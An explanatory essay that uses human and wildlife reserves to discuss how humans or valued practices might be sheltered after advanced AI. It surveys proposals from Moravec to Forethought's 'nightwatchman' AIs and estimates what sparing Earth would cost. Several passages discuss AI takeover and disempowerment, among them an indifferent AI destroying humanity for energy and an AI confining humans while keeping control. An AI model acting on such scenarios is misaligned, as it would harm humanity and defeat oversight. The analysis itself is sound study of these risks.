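# Protected reserves and enclaves for beings and values that cannot compete

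## What is a reserve for those who cannot compete, and why might one be needed?

The Indian government estimates that 50 people live on North Sentinel Island, which is about ten kilometres wide and lies in the Andaman Sea. They have resisted nearly all contact with outsiders. The Express Tribune reported that India declared the island a tribal reserve in 1956 and barred anyone from coming within five kilometres of it. Police and coast guard patrol those waters. The islanders have no immunity to common diseases, and the rights group Survival International, cited in Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India’s last ‘uncontacted’ tribe* (2026), says the nearby Great Andamanese peoples shrank by as much as 99% after contact.

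India protects the island of the Sentinelese so that they don't have to outbid or outfight the rest of the world to keep it, which nobody expects they could do. Some writers on advanced AI ask whether humans in general, or some of the things humans care about, could end up in a similar position once machines do nearly all work better and more cheaply.

### The parts of a reserve

A reserve here means land, resources or money that someone has withdrawn from open competition and holds for a being, a people or a practice. An enclave is a reserve whose inhabitants govern at least some of their own affairs. North Sentinel is such an extreme enclave that Indian officials do not know what the islanders call themselves. The island of Whenua Hou, off southern New Zealand, is a reserve but not an enclave. It is free of introduced predators and holds one of the three breeding populations of the kākāpō,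 a flightless nocturnal parrot.

Every reserve consists of the thing it shelters, a boundary, and a guarantor whose power keeps outsiders from taking what is inside. North Sentinel's boundary is the five-kilometre line, and its guarantor is the Indian state. A charitable fund's boundary is the legal terms on who may spend the money and for what, and its guarantor is whichever authority will enforce them.

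Outsiders can breach a reserve's boundary even while its guarantor is still protecting it. In 2025 an American in search of an online audience landed on North Sentinel for five minutes; he served 25 days in jail and paid a fine of about $161. In February 2026 police arrested two fishermen in the same waters. The Indian state noticed these breaches and punished them. But if the state itself leased the island to a developer, the islanders could probably do little about it, although they killed a missionary with arrows in 2018. The money such a lease would bring in is the reserve's opportunity cost, meaning what the reserved resources would yield in their most profitable other use.

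Fitness cost is the amount by which having a trait or value slows its holder's growth or spread compared with rivals who lack it. The kākāpō is an example. According to the Department of Conservation's *Kākāpō breeding season 2026* (2025), the birds breed only when rimu trees fruit heavily, every two to four years, and a female usually fledges a single chick. They still lived all over New Zealand until humans arrived, bringing hunting, habitat loss and new predators. A trait's fitness cost therefore depends on who the rivals are. Slow breeding was sustainable for a very long time but became disastrous when the rivals changed. By 1995 only 51 birds were left. On protected islands, and with a great deal of human help, the number had reached 325 by September 2026, according to the Department of Conservation's *Kākāpō population reaches new milestone* (2026).

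### What a small fitness cost does over time

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One grows at 3% a year, while the other has some trait or commitment that slows its growth to 2%. After *t* years, the slower group's share of their joint wealth is 1 / (1 + (1.03/1.02)^*t*).

| Years | Slower group's share of joint wealth | Slower group's wealth as a multiple of its starting wealth |
|---|---|---|
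| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 100 | 27% | 7 |
| 500 | 0.8% | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.006% | 400 million |

The slower group all but vanishes from the joint total, and over the same period it becomes rich beyond anything now on Earth.

A steady gap over a thousand years is a strong assumption, and it probably would not have held in past economies. Trammell and Patel explain why in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation. As long as production needs workers, adding machines makes each further machine less useful and each worker more valuable, so the heaviest savers lower their own returns and raise everyone else's wages. Once machines can replace workers completely, this effect stops, and those who persistently save more or earn higher returns keep getting richer relative to everyone else, unless taxes, wars or spendthrift heirs intervene. On this account, anything that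 makes a group spend what its rivals would reinvest puts it at a compounding competitive disadvantage.

But population can compound as well as wealth. *The past and future of good and evil*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, raises the possibility that insular, fertile subcultures such as the Amish will replace the present civilisation. A way of life that makes a group slower to accumulate wealth may also make its population grow faster. Trammell and Patel likewise expect that if governments permanently capped inequality, the future could belong to those with the most children. Whether a practice puts a group at a disadvantage therefore depends on what competition rewards, and the case for a reserve is weaker wherever births still matter more than capital.

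### Losing share and losing the means of life

A shrinking share of the economy does not by itself leave people without enough to live on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how humans might lose influence bit by bit without any revolt by AI systems, calls this milder outcome relative disempowerment: humans keep a good deal of wealth, perhaps more than they have today, but have less and less say over what the economy does. The paper describes this as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its chosen ends.

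A shrinking share threatens people's lives only if a resource they need, and that nobody can make more of, becomes too expensive for them, or if someone takes what they have by force.

To illustrate the price route with the same example, suppose the price of land and energy rises 3% a year, in step with the faster group's wealth, while the slower group's income grows 2% a year. A household in the slower group that starts by spending a tenth of its income on the land and energy it needs to survive will be spending all of it after about 236 years. After that, it can no longer afford enough of either, even though its income has grown more than a hundredfold and could buy almost anything else.

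The use of force does not depend on prices moving in this way. It becomes more likely as the shares of wealth diverge, because a group's ability to defend itself depends on its relative strength. A group with 0.8% of the joint wealth faces a neighbour with more than a hundred times its means, even if it is much richer than it used to be.

### Could humans be priced out?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems could take the price route in an economy that looks prosperous, an outcome they call absolute disempowerment. The argument begins with wages. Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), model an economy in which machines take over tasks in order of difficulty until they can do everything a human can, which economists in this debate call artificial general intelligence (AGI). In one of their illustrations, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and a poor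 substitute for it. Wages climb steeply until machines do about four-fifths of all tasks, then soon fall by about 85%. Restrepo (2025) reaches a related conclusion, that wages converge to the cost of the computing power that could do the same work and labour's share of national income goes to zero.

Meanwhile AI systems come to control a growing share of the economy's spending. They need land, energy and raw materials, and may use them more productively than humans do, so prices rise and these inputs move out of human uses. Firms also have less and less reason to maintain the supply chains that serve human customers, who account for a falling share of sales. Kulveit and colleagues expect an uneven result, in which entertainment and other products of cheap cognition could be abundant while necessities become unaffordable.

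The argument assumes that humans are mainly buyers who used to live on wages and who own too little of whatever is becoming scarce. It also assumes that the AI systems have budgets that no human claims, either because some of them in effect own themselves, which the authors think possible, or because they direct firms whose profits never reach most people.

Economists reply that if humans own the land and capital, rising land prices increase human income. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of world income now goes to natural resources, and they suppose this share would rise towards 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually filled the world. Whoever owned the land by then would collect nearly all income, including payments from the machines, so they would not be priced out.

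*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) makes the reply more exact with a small formal model. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by a single author who made extensive use of AI tools. It considers an economy with one good that automation makes ever cheaper and another, such as land, in fixed supply. In this model, automation raises the price of the fixed good only if total spending on the automated good falls. If people buy so much more of the automated good that their total spending on it rises, the price of land falls. So the price rise that the argument depends on is not automatic.

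Song then calculates how much of the land each person ends up using, which is a weighted average of their share of land ownership and their share of all purchasing power other than land rent. With equal weights, a group that owns 10% of the land and has 1% of the other purchasing power uses 5.5% of the land. It chooses to rent out nearly half of what it owns because it prefers other goods. A group with no land but the same share of other purchasing power uses 0.5%.

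The model gives the reply limited support, but it leaves out much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. Its automated sector uses no land, whereas they worry about machines that need a lot of it. The model also doesn't include a minimum that a person needs to survive.

How reassuring the reply is depends on who owns what. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth, by Trammell and Patel's figures, and real estate makes up about half of the wealth held by the poorer half. Land accounts for less than half of a house's value. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which suggests how little scarce land a typical homeowner holds. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, accept that people who enter the transition with little savings could be unable to support themselves afterwards, and they compare redistribution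 schemes.

The reply also assumes that property rights will still be enforced. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, a response to Trammell and Patel, lists the unstated assumptions in their essay, among them that private property claims are respected indefinitely and at any scale, and that humans keep making sensible investment decisions even when they are intellectually outmatched. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* argues more broadly that economists change the parameters but leave the structure of society as it was, which makes most of their models of this period irrelevant or misleading. That seems too sweeping for the whole literature, but it is a strong objection on property, because a rise in the price of land makes seizing it more profitable by the same amount that it enriches the owner.

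The remaining worry is narrower than the one Kulveit and colleagues began with. Owners with secure title have little to fear from prices. People who own nothing have more to fear, as do owners whose title depends on a state that may no longer need them. Animals are worse off than either group, since a kākāpō cannot own its island and gains nothing when the land becomes valuable.

### Beings and values

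The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), distinguishes three things that usually go together: labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When parents hire a guard to watch their children, the guard does the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith thinks that human labour will be hopelessly uncompetitive in the long run. Human values need not be, because AI systems might work, earn and fight on behalf of humans, who would then spend the proceeds as they liked.

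Sheltering a being means securing what keeps it alive and well. The kākāpō needs such shelter, and so would a person with no savings in an economy without wages. Their needs are roughly fixed, so a fixed amount of land, food and energy can meet them even if their share of total resources shrinks.

Sheltering a value means protecting a practice that slows its holders' growth. A community that values leisure and stops work one day in seven has a seventh less working time than rivals who do not stop. People who keep a rule against deception forgo every gain that a lie would have brought. The holders need not be weak. An AI system that refuses to lie might match its rivals at everything else and still lose ground to one that lies when lying is useful. Holders of such a value can also catch up at any time by dropping it, an option the kākāpō does not have, so a reserve for a value can fail even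 if all its inhabitants survive and prosper.

### Why not subsidise or regulate instead?

Many handicaps are temporary, and a subsidy for schooling or better tools can remove them. A fitness cost inherent in a being or value is permanent, so the payments must continue forever. To keep the two groups in the earlier example level, the faster one must give the slower one about 0.5% of its wealth every year. Both then grow at 2.5%, and the yearly payment doubles every 28 years. A third group that takes no part in the arrangement keeps growing at 3% and outgrows both, so the subsidy is itself a fitness cost to the group that pays it.

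Nobody needs half the world's wealth to live, and a subsidy that covers only necessities would be far cheaper. But it would have to keep pace with the price of land and energy, and the payer could reconsider every year. A reserve holds the land or the energy source, so rising prices do not affect its inhabitants. The difference is one of degree, because a reserve's guarantor can also change its mind. But ending a reserve usually takes a deliberate act, whereas a subsidy lapses when someone fails to pay.

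Regulation has another weakness. A slower party still loses when everyone obeys the rules against fraud and violence. The parties also cannot always agree to slow down together. Carlsmith points out that agreement can end an arms race because every side would prefer smaller arsenals. It does not work with a rival that values growth for its own sake, because such a rival does not want to slow down. He calls such value systems "locust-like".

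He says the usual answer is to constrain the competition itself, by forbidding anyone to create such agents or by limiting everyone's growth, reproduction and military power. He thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this, but it frightens him because control on that scale could produce tyranny or stagnation. A reserve needs much less control because it constrains competition only within one bounded place. However, the world outside keeps growing. On the figures above, the inhabitants' strength relative to their neighbours falls by about 1% a year, which weakens their ability to hold the boundary without the guarantor.

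## What reserves have been proposed for the time after advanced AI?

People have suggested reserves for humans since at least the 1990s, usually in a few paragraphs of a work about something else. Five questions make the suggestions easier to compare: what would the reserve shelter, where would it be, who would guarantee it, who would pay for it, and could people leave? Hardly any author answers all five, and several don't say who the guarantor would be, even though the other answers depend on it.

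### Early versions

In *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would match human intelligence and then far surpass it. According to Baum and Owe's summary in *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (2022), he suggested that AIs and enhanced humans would pursue their goals away from Earth, while ordinary humans would keep the planet for their own ambitions.

In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec told Blair that the American pension system was already running short of workers to support the retired, so the government would have to top it up from general revenue, including taxes on companies. The government could then give pensions to workers displaced by machines, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. Moravec thought that many people would choose to leave this retirement by uploading themselves into computers and becoming "ex humans".

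The government that levies the tax is the nearest thing to a guarantor in this plan. It would have to keep taxing companies whose machines are far smarter than its inspectors, and it is hard to see what power it would have over the machines in space. When the book came out, The Futurist (1999) reported that Moravec had mused that humans might sink to the status of pets or of animals in a nature preserve. He also seems not to have expected the division, or humans' comfortable retirement on Earth, to last. In *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), an earlier profile, he foresaw a machine civilisation in space that would eventually absorb the Earth, and he thought this desirable.

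*The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes futures in which unchecked evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change the fitness function of intelligent life, the rule that decides which traits help their holders to multiply. Only an authority without rivals, which he calls a singleton, could carry out such a policy. It might, for example, tax traits that give a competitive advantage and subsidise the ones people value, until the valued traits were no longer a disadvantage.

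This protection applies everywhere the authority can reach rather than in a particular place, so nobody can leave it. Nobody can stay outside and outgrow those who pay, either, which is the problem that undermines a voluntary subsidy. But it requires the scale of control that Carlsmith fears could end in tyranny or stagnation.

In one scenario in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), the Earth is divided into machine zones, mixed zones where people live among machines and hybrids, and human-only zones that exclude machines as clever as people. The arrangement depends on property rights, so the human-only zones are safe only as long as the machines respect human ownership of land. In his "zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals. The AI is about as strong a guarantor as anyone could have, but these people have no say in what it does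 with them, so their reserve is not an enclave.

### Keeping the Earth and giving up the rest

Baum and Owe turn Moravec's division of territory into a general proposal. They would preserve Earth and some space around it for humans and all other life on the planet. Everywhere else within reach, they would allow "radical optimisation", their term for rearranging matter into whatever has the most moral value. For instance, a planet might become a giant mind with pleasant experiences.

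They present the choice through a thought experiment in which a genie, limited only by the laws of physics, will grant one wish about the cosmos but cannot do any moral reasoning of its own. Humans are products of evolution and are unlikely to be the best possible arrangement of matter by most moral standards, so a wish for the best possible cosmos might get them all killed and replaced. Some people feel that a better thing should replace a worse one. Others think it monstrous to ask people to bring about the deaths of themselves and everyone they love. A territorial split gives both camps nearly everything they want, because the Earth is such a small part of the cosmos.

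The paper also makes a political argument for a split. Groups that disagree about the future of the cosmos might go to war over it, in a world that had about 13,400 nuclear weapons in 2020, but most of them could perhaps accept a split. The paper also presents the split as a hedge. If an AI told to maximise happiness filled the cosmos with worthless smiley faces, the Earth would still hold something of value.

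Baum and Owe concede in a footnote that the hedge fails if the same error destroys the boundary. This is a serious gap because the hedge is most valuable when the system has misunderstood its instructions, and a system that misunderstands "happiness" could also misunderstand "the Earth and its vicinity."

Baum and Owe also consider whether the separation is needed at all. Humans might instead live alongside the superior beings, who could help them with their problems and keep them as pets or as specimens of historical interest. Baum and Owe reply that the Earth would not really be preserved under this arrangement. They suggest that beings who would enjoy having humans as pets might enjoy the Earth even more as a sort of wildlife preserve. They may be right, but this argument makes the reserve depend on the superior beings' tastes.

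The boundary would keep outsiders out, but it would also restrict the inhabitants. The inhabitants could not spread beyond the Earth's vicinity, and they might have to give up some space missions and some astronomy.

Several variants follow from the same reasoning. The rest of the cosmos could be divided among moral factions, so that each could optimise its share in its own way without agreeing on a single goal. Other inhabited planets could have preserves of their own. If the optimising beings later discovered a better way to optimise, they would face the question humans had faced, whether to let something better replace them. Baum and Owe suggest the same answer, which would leave the early beings in a ring around the Earth while the improved version continued outwards.

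The paper leaves open where the boundary should run and what should happen on either side of it, as questions for future research. It also names no guarantor. The genie would uphold the split for as long as physics allows, but a real agreement among humans or AIs would need somebody to enforce it. Baum and Owe describe an earlier and more generous split from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which would turn almost all of the accessible universe into matter optimised for pleasure and reserve the whole Milky Way for humans and other life from Earth.

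*Sanctuary for Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends a similar reserve for a different reason. The author assumes that work on AI safety succeeds and that humans get to decide the future of the universe. They might fill it with people like themselves or with something stranger, such as human minds running on computers. The post's appendix argues that a universe of such digital people could be thousands or millions of times better, provided that they matter as much as biological people, need fewer resources, and make the universe better by being more numerous. But the people deciding would suspect that the stranger future had no room for them. The author compares deciding under that suspicion to reasoning with a gun pointed at one's head.

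One post proposes committing in advance to keep the Earth or the Solar System for humans forever, so that people could decide what to do with the rest of the universe on the merits. The commitment works only if people believe in it before they need the reserve. Someone who doubts that the reserve will last a thousand years still has a selfish reason to vote for a universe full of humans. The post does not discuss who would keep the promise or pay for it. It is also unclear about whom the promise covers, since it refers both to sanctuary for everyone now alive and to a place for humans in general. Only the second would cover children born after the promise is made.

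Comments under the post raise two further problems. One commenter points out that an AI with only a little kindness might let humans live but keep control of the future for itself. People inside a sanctuary could find it hard to tell whether they had chosen it or an AI had confined them there. Another commenter lists reasons to prefer life in a computer even if it were no cheaper, including a longer life, room for a thousand years of memories, and worlds that physics does not allow. If many people came to agree, they would want a way out of the sanctuary, and the post does not say whether there would be one.

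### A world that is nearly all preserve

*AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the recent proposal with the most political detail. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres. They hold AI at the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s and delay superintelligence until 2040.

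*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* quotes, in edited form, a passage in which the world has three kinds of territory by 2036. Industrial zones contain giant mines and factories full of robots. "Arcologies" are tall complexes of homes and shops with nature around them. The other 99% of the world is historic and nature preserve, where Yosemite, Paris and New York look much as they did in 2025 but have many more tourists.

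The zones exist mainly for security. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not a listed author, gives two reasons in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If one country's economy grew by 150% a year and its rival's by 100%, the first would be about nine times as large after ten years and could crush the other. Somebody could also use the technology behind a cancer cure to make a biological weapon. The governments therefore confine AI-driven growth to zones that all of them monitor. A secondary benefit is that nobody has a 200-storey factory built next to their home.

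Plan A draws its boundary around the industry, whereas India's boundary around North Sentinel encloses the people it protects. Plan A therefore doesn't require anyone to list the places that deserve protection, but it also leaves nobody responsible for looking after the 99%.

Plan A gives people a "citizen's dividend" that rises with the production of computing power. It grows from $25,000 a head in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for extreme deflation. Most people need it, since only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario. People can spend the dividend where they like, so they can leave the preserves for an arcology or visit as tourists.

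The guarantor is at first a group of governments, but this changes partway through. Each country regulates its own companies and the others verify that it does, with no single global regulator. Alexander reports that the planners want to get what they need from the deal within a decade or two because it would probably fall apart if they waited fifty years. He cites the New START arms treaty, which Russia and the United States let lapse in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years.

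Around 2040, the governments hand what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" to AIs that researchers have by then made trustworthy. These AIs could refuse to launch nuclear weapons for someone attempting a coup. Humans keep the "policy layer" of day-to-day decisions. Land use seems to belong to the policy layer, so a later government could presumably open a preserve to mining without any AI intervening. Plan A puts the chance that something like it happens at only 5–20%.

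### Who looks after the preserves?

*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* begins with a scenario in which nature reserves cover 99% of the world. According to the paper, they cover 18.43% today, and governments are struggling to reach 30% by 2030. The scenario more than triples that target without explaining who wanted the expansion or how they achieved it.

The author considers two ways this might have happened. One is that people might drift to the arcologies because there is no longer any economic activity elsewhere. But buildings rot without upkeep, and a place like Yosemite needs people to maintain its paths and monitor its wildlife. Abandonment would return much land to the wild, but there is no assurance that anybody would value the result.

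Alternatively, someone might plan the preserves and negotiate with the people who live there. The author thinks this would be as large a project as Plan A, and knows of no organisation that could take it on. Some people would refuse to move. In the scenario, a relative of the reader receives a huge sum for land in an industrial zone, but this leaves open what happens to people who won't sell at any price. If preservation were left to the market, the richest communities would probably preserve themselves, and their version of history would survive in place of everyone else's.

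One commenter argued in reply that automation changes what is scarce. Industry and housing can be concentrated, and farming, which takes up most of the land people use, can move indoors if electricity and labour are cheap enough. A commenter also expected land not to become scarce, at least while humans can still overrule the machines, because even early superintelligence would need at most 1% of the planet's surface.

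The proposed answer to the problem of upkeep was "more AI". On this view, if AI systems cannot manage a preserve, the transition has not gone far enough for the problem to be urgent. The post had already answered part of this with two points. First, much of the knowledge needed for conservation exists only locally and has not been digitised, and some communities would resist outsiders who came to collect it. Second, robots would cost more to use in an old town than in a new zone built for them, so somebody would need a reason to send them there. The first point looks weaker, because AI systems as capable as the scenario's could presumably learn much of a local craft from anyone willing to teach it. The second is about priorities, so better machines would not resolve it.

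Another commenter suggested that inhabited places already function as preserves, because zoning rules make them change much more slowly than the new industrial areas. This largely answers the complaint about the 99%. Most of that land would be ordinary towns and countryside where factories are not allowed, so comparing it with today's nature reserves is misleading.

But a ban on factories does not keep a place as it is. If farming moves indoors, a farming village loses the activity that shaped it, even if no one builds a factory nearby. The author also argued that tourists would need new infrastructure, which would alter the landscape. Another objection was that the purpose of the preserves remains vague. A preserve for visitors needs different management from one that cleans the air, or one that people value simply because it exists.

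Money and labour need not be obstacles in a world where nearly everyone has a large income and no job, but no one has the duty to organise the work. The author also worries that the preserves could end up paying residents to act out lives that had been ordinary only a few years before.

### Reserving work for humans

A reserve can also consist of jobs. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) designs a system in which AI agents own assets, make contracts and pay for their own computing power and electricity. Transactions run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Xu expects these agents to displace people across white-collar professions and recommends "human-only" service zones and progressive taxes on the agents' surplus to fund basic infrastructure for everyone.

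Xu mentions the zones in a single clause and does not say which services they would cover, whether they would be physical places, or who would make up the difference in price when an AI agent offered the same service for far less. The zones would also be harder to police than a coastline, since a human provider could secretly let an AI do the work.

It is unclear who would do the policing. Xu wants critical infrastructure to stay under human jurisdiction, with emergency kill switches, but would also place the agents' infrastructure under organisations that run on automated rules and members' votes, and the voters may include AI agents. The paper suggests a human-only zone but does not include a design for one. It also shows signs of haste: Xu discloses using AI tools to draft parts of it, and its conclusion opens with the stray words "Gemini said".

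### A guarantor on every spacecraft

By contrast, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (26 August 2026) is almost entirely about the guarantor. It develops a passing suggestion from *AI 2040*'s supplement on space governance. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people.

Distance makes protection difficult. If an aggressor conquers an inhabited galaxy, the neighbours may need millions of years to hear of it and prepare a response, and each would rather leave that burden to another. Forethought concludes that the guarantor must already be there and prevent violations, because nobody could punish them in time.

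In one proposal, every probe that leaves the Solar System would carry a superintelligent AI called a nightwatchman, which would keep a decisive strategic advantage over everyone in the probe's colony. It would monitor heavy industry and the creation of other AIs, and it would stop the colonists from seizing other people's resources, endangering the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale. It might also collect taxes for public goods. The colonists would govern themselves in everything else, so each colony would be an enclave. They could send out further ships only if each carried a copy of the nightwatchman.

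Forethought acknowledges that the arrangement is a lock-in and that its rules could be badly designed. Rules that are too broad and too hard to change might close off moral progress, while rules that are too narrow or too easy to change would let rogue actors get around them. If all the nightwatchmen are identical, a single bug affects every colony, but varying their designs raises the chance that at least one is faulty. One faulty nightwatchman may be enough to cause a catastrophe if it is physically possible to set off a process that destroys everything in its path at the speed of light. Forethought also notes that the arrangement would require extensive surveillance.

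One suggestion is that the nightwatchmen switch themselves off once the galaxies are too far apart to affect one another, but colonies could then cause suffering unchecked. Forethought says it would probably oppose the whole scheme without a guarantee that the AI would enforce only the narrow code.

A guarantor of property also makes the initial distribution permanent. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects to Plan A's later stages on this ground. In the epilogue, wealth from before advanced AI turns into lasting rights over cosmic resources, and some people buy up other people's galaxies. Those who lose out are still rich by the standards of 2026, but the post rejects a permanent underclass as the default. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, a co-author explained that the epilogue was meant to make possible solutions concrete, and that by then people should in practice mostly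 be handing such questions to AIs.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it shelters | Where | Guarantor | Who pays | May people leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Ordinary humans | Earth | Left open; a taxing government implied | Companies, through taxes | Yes, as "ex humans" |
| Bostrom (2004) | Beings and ways of life that evolution would eliminate | Everywhere | **Named:** a single world authority | Presumably the same authority | No |
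| Tegmark's zones | Humans and their property | Human-only zones on Earth | Left open; relies on respect for property rights | Presumably the human owners | Yes, to the mixed zones |
| Baum and Owe | Humans and other life from Earth | Earth and its vicinity | Left open | Left open | They could not expand beyond it |
| *Sanctuary for Humans* | Humans, at least those now alive | Earth or the Solar System | Left open | Left open | Left open |
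| *AI 2040* | Landscapes, towns and cities | 99% of the world | **Named:** governments that inspect one another, joined by AIs around 2040 | A dividend supports people; upkeep left open | Yes |
| Xu | Human work | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Forethought | Self-governing colonies | Every settled star system | **Named:** a superintelligent AI in each | Possibly the colonists, through taxes | Only with a copy of the AI |

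## How much would a reserve cost, and does cheapness protect it?

Several of these proposals leave open who would pay for the reserve, perhaps because the bill looks so small. The Earth intercepts very little of the Sun's light. Seen from the Sun, it is a disc with a radius of 6.37 million metres. By the time sunlight has travelled 150 billion metres to reach it, the light has spread over a sphere of that radius. The Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

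π × (6.37 million m)² / (4π × (150 billion m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Suppose a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. It could leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight and lose only that fraction of its energy. Whether it would leave the gap depends less on the gap's size than on the AI's goals and whether it has rivals.

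### What the bill covers

The gap would light the whole planet, providing far more energy than humans need to stay alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone's. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

| What the reserve supplies | Watts | Share of the Sun's output |
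|---|---|---|
| Energy that all human bodies use | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Energy that human civilisation uses today | about 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Energy that plant life stores | about 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The wattages in the two middle rows come from the researcher Carl Shulman, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024).

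The smaller figures understate how much energy life needs. People get 800 gigawatts from food, but growing that food takes much more sunlight. Plants store only a small fraction of the light that falls on the planet, but the rest keeps the oceans liquid and the rain falling. An AI could shelter humans with an amount of energy near the top of the table, but keeping the Earth alive takes the amount in the bottom row.

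An AI could also economise by keeping minds without bodies. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach, and that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. Anyone who thinks an upload is only a copy would regard this as death. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AIs would probably let humanity live on a sliver of the universe. In the discussion under the post, its author describes an option that would use even fewer resources. A stingy superintelligence could let everyone now alive die and still preserve humanity in some sense by rebuilding it later from genetic data and internet archives.

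A reserve could also take far more resources. Computers need matter as well as power, and the Sun contains the vast majority of the matter within four light-years. If an AI wanted to take the Sun apart for its material, leaving a gap in the collectors would not help, and the reserve would have to include the star. For an AI confined to the solar system, that is nearly all the matter available. But *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts about four billion galaxies within reach. If each has 100 billion stars, the Sun is about 2.5 parts in 10²¹ of the total. So an AI that will spread across the universe gives up a far smaller share of its resources by sparing the whole Sun than an AI confined to the solar system gives up by leaving a gap in its collectors.

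Greenblatt's billionth is much larger than this because most of it is what the AIs would lose through delay. Their industry would start on Earth, and at full speed it could boil the oceans or destroy the biosphere. To keep humans alive, the AIs would have to slow down while they built shelters and moved people into them. Greenblatt thinks this would probably take less than a month, and very likely less than a year. He expects sparing the Earth itself to take longer, though less than three years. Meanwhile, the expansion of the universe is carrying the most distant reachable galaxies out of reach for good, and a billionth of the four billion reachable galaxies is four galaxies.

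### A small cost is still a cost

In September 2024 Yudkowsky argued that superintelligences wouldn't leave the Earth alone just because the solar system is so big. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, then had about $170 billion. $77 is the same fraction of that fortune as the Earth's share is of the Sun's light, but Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. He can easily afford to, but his wealth doesn't give him a reason to. Similarly, an AI that placed no value on the Earth would lose a little energy by letting sunlight reach it and get nothing in return.

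People might offer to pay for their sunlight. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, a fast country needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, while a slow country needs 50. If the fast country makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of the slow country's hot dogs, each has as much food as before, but the fast country works only 25 hours and the slow country 45.

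But this result compares trading with not trading, and assumes that both countries continue to exist and keep their land. A much stronger party could instead take the land and use it itself. Trade is then the better choice only if the weaker party can produce more from the land, in goods the stronger party wants, than the stronger party could. Horses failed this test when cars arrived. They could still pull carts, but for most owners that work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

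Shulman's figures show how far humans might be from keeping their share of the Earth's energy by working for it. If solar panels captured 5–10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, each person's share would be about a million watts. A human brain uses 20 watts, so if computers become as efficient as brains, one person's share could run 50,000 AI workers of human ability. At $100 an hour around the clock, each would earn $876,000 a year, and together they would earn about $44 billion, which Shulman rounds up to more than $50 billion. Nobody would pay such wages once there were 400 trillion of these workers, so the dollar figure only indicates scale. The physical comparison is more informative. A person would have to be as useful as 50,000 AI workers to keep their share through work.

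A million watts would enrich an owner with secure title but, like valuable land, would also tempt anyone strong enough to seize it. A reserve that is only a shelter would be far less tempting, since the 100 watts one body needs to stay alive would run only five AI workers. The temptation also shrinks once industry leaves the planet. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as the Earth does.

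### Would an AI care even a trillionth?

A slight wish to protect a reserve might be enough to save it, even if its small need for resources is not enough alone. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued this in several exchanges with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One was in the comments on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, which argues that a wholly indifferent AI would destroy us for the energy in the biosphere, or by using up the Sun.

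In his reply, Christiano estimates that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth of total resources by killing humans. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more on protecting the environment or honouring gods that most of them doubt exist. Elsewhere he estimates that people devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. An AI could therefore be a million times less kind than humans and still give up a trillionth of its resources, the low end of his range, to keep them alive.

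Soares also argues that humans would be dangerous to leave alone because they might build a second superintelligence. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely by devoting much less than a trillionth of its resources to security.

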